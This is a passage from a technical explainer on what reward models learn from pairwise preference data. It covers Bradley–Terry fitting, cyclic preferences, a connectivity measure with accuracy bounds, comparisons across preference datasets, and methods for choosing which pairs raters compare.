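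A KL penalty doesn't fix this either. With 90% of comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_3$, the penalty would pull $\theta$ from 0.60 back towards zero, which reduces the damage, but no penalty weight could make $\theta$ negative. The developer would need more comparisons involving $a_2$ for that, or a policy with a second parameter.

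## Connectivity and margin in real preference datasets

We could easily see which comparisons the developer should add in the example with $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ because we knew the true rewards, which real datasets don't include. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) therefore start from the recorded comparisons and ask what these determine, whether or not the raters' choices follow any scores.

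### Win rates for compared pairs

Let $W_x(y,y')$ be the probability that a record shows $y$ beating $y'$ on prompt $x$. The conditional preference distribution is the win rate between two responses, given that raters compared them:

$$\omega_x(y,y') = \frac{W_x(y,y')}{W_x(y,y') + W_x(y',y)}.$$

If 30% of the records show C beating A and 10% show A beating C, then C's win rate against A is 30/40, or 75%. If raters never compare A with B, the same calculation gives 0/0, which is undefined. Unlimited data from the same source therefore determine the win rate of every compared pair, but no other.

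A Bradley–Terry model fits these win rates if each response has a positive strength $h$ and the odds of $y$ over $y'$ equal $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$. The score is then $\log h$. Odds have to multiply along a chain, so if A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, A has to beat C four times in five. But this condition applies only to pairs that raters compared. With one pair per prompt, the compared pairs never form a cycle, so a table of scores can fit any preferences that aren't unanimous. An ordinary preference dataset can therefore be inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model only under a further assumption, such as a reward model that shares parameters between prompts.

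### Independent winners and losers

Pukdee and colleagues connect this condition to how the pairs are generated. Suppose winners are drawn from $p^+$ and losers independently from $p^-$, as in the density-ratio reading of DPO. The odds of $y$ over $y'$ are then $h(y)/h(y')$ with $h = p^+/p^-$, which is the required form. The score is the log density ratio, as in noise contrastive estimation. Conversely, any win rates that fit a Bradley–Terry model could have come from some pair of independent sources.

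They need not have come from such sources, though. Let A, B and C have scores 0, 1 and 2, and let raters compare each pair equally often. C then makes up 54% of the winners and 13% of the losers, and these shares are reversed for A, so the log density ratios of C and A differ by 2.85. A Bradley–Terry model fits the same data perfectly and gives the correct gap of 2. The density-ratio reading fails because the winner here depends on which loser it faced.

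*What Matters in Data for DPO?* presents its density-ratio formula for the DPO optimum as free of the Bradley–Terry assumption. However, the formula assumes that winners and losers are independent, and such preferences always fit a Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence, such as when someone writes each winner by editing the loser, as a warning that a Bradley–Terry model may not fit. The example shows that the model can fit even when the dependence is strong.

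### What fitting recovers when no scores fit

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle, and the fitted win rates depend on the mix of comparisons. In the table, A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common:

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True win rates | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Fitted, no comparisons of A with C | 80% | 80% | 94% |
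| Fitted, 10% of comparisons between A and C | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Fitted, a third of comparisons between A and C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without comparisons of A and C, the model fits every recorded win rate perfectly but is badly wrong about that pair.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the logistic loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\}) \sim \tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega_x(y,y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

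where $\tilde P$ describes how often raters compare each pair, whoever wins. Fitting therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model in KL divergence, and pairs with more comparisons count for more, as they did for the one-parameter policy.

An experiment checked the theorem by adding cycles to synthetic preferences without changing the closest Bradley–Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to those scores with and without the cycles. The predicted win rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average without cycles and by 6.6 with them.

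*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a different notion of "closest". It fits scores to the log-odds of the win rates by least squares, weighting every pair equally. In the cyclic example, this gives A, B and C equal scores, however often each pair is compared. But the method needs estimates of all three win rates, so the data must include comparisons of A with C.

### The connectivity degree

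Whether a reward model will work on new responses depends on how the training pairs relate to those responses. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of scoring functions that the model can represent, and let $Q$ be the distribution of prompts and responses on which a developer will test it. Pukdee and colleagues define the connectivity degree as

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g \in \mathcal H} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim Q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x,y) - g(x,y)\big]},$$

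where $\Delta f$ is the margin that $f$ gives a pair. The formula searches for the two scoring functions that are hardest to tell apart on the training pairs, relative to how much they disagree on the test responses. If two functions agree on every compared pair and still disagree on the test responses, the degree is zero and their difference lies in the null space.

Suppose a table of scores for $m$ responses to one prompt is tested on all of them equally, and let $v$ be the difference between the two sets of scores. The numerator of the fraction is then $v^\top L v$ and the denominator is $\|v\|^2/m$. The degree is therefore $m$ times the Fiedler value, calculated using each pair's share of the comparisons instead of its count. In the earlier chain of four items, with four comparisons of A and B, two of B and C, and four of C and D, the degree is 0.61. Spreading the comparisons evenly over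 all six pairs would raise it to 2.67. A typical dataset has one pair per prompt, so a table of scores has a degree of exactly zero if the test includes any other responses.

A linear reward $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$ can have a positive degree on the same data. If the features average zero over the test responses to each prompt, then

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \lambda_{\min}\big(\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_P\, \Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\big).$$

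$\Sigma_P$ averages $dd^\top$ over the training pairs, where $d$ is the difference between two responses' features, and $\Sigma_Q$ averages $\phi\phi^\top$ over the test responses. The smallest eigenvalue belongs to the combination of features that varies least in the training pairs relative to the test responses. In the example of answers with zero to nine facts and zero to nine digressions, the seven labels covered both features, but each compared two answers that differed by a single fact or digression. The full set of 100 answers varies much more, so the degree is only 0.05.

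### From connectivity to accuracy

Assume that Bradley–Terry holds, that the true score $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal H$, and that all scores stay within a fixed limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted score $\hat r$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta \hat r - \Delta r^*)^2\big] \le \frac{C}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\left(\mathfrak{R}_n + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

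on test pairs. $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how easily the model can fit random noise in $n$ comparisons, and $C$ and $M$ depend on the limit on the scores.

The proof uses the bounded scores to show that the curvature of the logistic loss stays above a positive constant, so a nearly minimal loss implies that the margins on compared pairs are nearly correct. By the definition of connectivity, the squared error on the test pairs is then at most $2/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ times the squared error on the compared pairs.

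The bound grows without limit as connectivity approaches zero, and at exactly zero it gives no guarantee for any number of labels. Halving the degree of connectivity doubles the bound, and because the last term shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, returning that term to its previous size takes four times as many labels. The bound of Shah and colleagues shrinks faster, like $1/n$, but it applies only to tables of scores, while this one also covers neural networks.

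Margin matters because an error smaller than the true margin can't reverse the order of two responses. Pukdee and colleagues bound accuracy from below by the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least $k$, minus a penalty proportional to $1/(k^2 \lambda_{\text{conn}})$, with $k$ chosen to maximize the bound.

### Experiments with known scores

These predictions were tested on a small synthetic problem in which 16 random vectors served as both prompts and responses. A two-layer network defined the true scores, and a second network of the same design learned from comparisons.

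The experiment varied the margin by spacing each prompt's scores evenly while keeping their ranking, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. This raised accuracy, most of all when there were few labels. Pairs with the smallest original margins improved the most.

To vary connectivity, they drew losers with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$ and chose the winners to match, so the true scores stayed the same. A large negative $\alpha$ gives mostly bad losers, and a large positive one gives losers almost as good as the winners. Connectivity peaked at about 4.0 for $\alpha = -0.5$ and fell to 0.03 at $\alpha = -16$ and 0.006 at $\alpha = 16$. This peak is plausible because winners have probability proportional to $e^{(1+\alpha)r^*}$, so at $\alpha = -0.5$ they favor high scores as strongly as losers favor low ones, and together the two groups cover the whole range.

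Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. The degree describes the worst pair of functions in $\mathcal H$, so the true score may be easy to learn even if some other score would be hard to learn.

In a third experiment, the losers were chosen to maximise connectivity. This made no difference to accuracy when margins were small. It helped only when the true scores had been scaled up, which widens margins and lowers connectivity.

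### Four datasets and one test

In the real-data experiment, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They used frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as inputs, which are the vectors that model computes to represent a text. They tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with labels from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

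| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity, in ten-thousandths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which is consistent with its much higher connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues point out that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. UltraFeedback did best despite having lower connectivity than SHP, and they attribute this to its larger margins.

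This is weak evidence for the theory. With two explanatory quantities and only four datasets, most possible results could be explained in a similar way. One comparison also goes against the theory, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is no lower. UltraFeedback also had an obvious advantage because the test was on UltraFeedback.

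Another difference is that the table gives the margins each model learned, whereas the theorem concerns true margins on the test pairs. If Skywork's scores are the target, the true margins are identical for all four models. The learned margins also depend on how consistent each model's training labels were and how long it trained.

Differences between raters could also explain some of the results. Each model learned from its own dataset's labels but was tested on agreement with Skywork. Connectivity depends only on which responses raters compared, so it doesn't reflect differences between datasets in how often raters disagree with Skywork.

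The absolute values are puzzling because the version of connectivity in this experiment equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's value is 0.0009. Estimation error may be part of the reason, because the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and the smallest eigenvalue of such a large matrix is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. The measure also depends on scale. Doubling every feature difference in the training pairs quadruples it, so SHP may rank first partly because its paired responses differ more. For now, the measure seems more useful for ranking datasets than for estimating the expected error.

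Freezing the embeddings also makes the problem easier than ordinary preference training, which adjusts the whole network. A larger set of scoring functions can only lower the degree, so a low degree for a linear reward means an equally low or lower one for any richer model that includes the linear one, but a high degree doesn't guarantee that the richer model's will be high.

Finally, accurate rankings don't guarantee a good policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which it controlled the preferred response's reward-model score and its margin over the rejected response. With the same preferred responses, widening the average margin from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6 to 33.0. With the margin held at about 3.5, better preferred responses raised the score from 24.3 to 33.0. Wide margins may make an ordering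 easier to learn, but this policy improved far more when the preferred responses were better.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

If connectivity is low, a developer can ask raters for different comparisons. The natural guide is Fisher information, which measures how precisely labels determine the weights. For a linear reward, one label contributes $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. Suppose again that each fact is worth $\log 3$, and raters compare two answers that differ only in their number of facts:

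| Extra facts in the better answer | Its win rate | Squared difference | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 90% | 4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 96% | 9 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 25 | 0.10 |

The connectivity degree depends only on the squared difference, so it favours the last row, where raters almost always agree and each label provides little information. However, one can compute it without knowing the scores.

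Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose each batch of pairs to maximise the determinant of the total information matrix, a classical rule called D-optimal design. They apply it to the last layer of a reward model and retrain after every batch. This rule beat rules based only on uncertainty or only on variety, and gave more stable results, in tests that used responses from three language models and a stronger reward model in place of raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that such methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

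Shen and colleagues also got better reward models from the same number of labels when raters compared answers to different prompts. Such comparisons help determine the constant in the reward that can otherwise differ from prompt to prompt. But they tested the models on rankings within each prompt, where this constant cancels, so the improvement probably came from a wider variety of feature differences.

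D-optimal design is meant to estimate all the weights well, which can waste labels if one only needs to know which response is better. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) stop labelling a pair once the confidence interval for its margin excludes zero. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that always shrinks the widest interval needs about 10,000 labels to order every pair correctly, while theirs needs about 200. However, half of those 200 go to the pair with the 0.1 margin, where a mistake would lose very little reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of the reward model affects the final policy.

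Han, Goyal and Ma's criterion targets the policy itself, so a poorly measured direction does little harm if the policy barely uses it, even though that direction alone could make the connectivity degree tiny. They also prove that if the ideal policy is close enough to the reference policy, a developer can compute a nearly optimal design from the reference policy before collecting any labels. In simulations with linear rewards, the shortfall with their design was 4–44% smaller than with a design aimed at ranking, and 58–61% smaller than with a one-batch version of an active-learning method for DPO.

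Han, Goyal and Ma's guarantee assumes that the candidate responses to every prompt differ in every identifiable direction. They call this assumption mild, but eight responses can differ in at most seven independent directions, far fewer than a language model has. Differences pooled across many prompts could cover the remaining directions, but only if someone generates suitable responses, because choosing among existing pairs can't add a direction in which none of them differ.

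The practical evidence for language models is mixed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. They compared random pairs with a method that first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. The method brought little or no gain in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that random samples from the current policy are already informative enough.

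This result is evidence against choosing the pairs with the widest gap, more than against selection in general. Such pairs resemble the last row of the table, where the winner is nearly certain, and Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal design beat a similar rule. Selection still helped in one unstable case. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety model as the judge, random pairs lowered its average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs, while the selected pairs left it almost unchanged.
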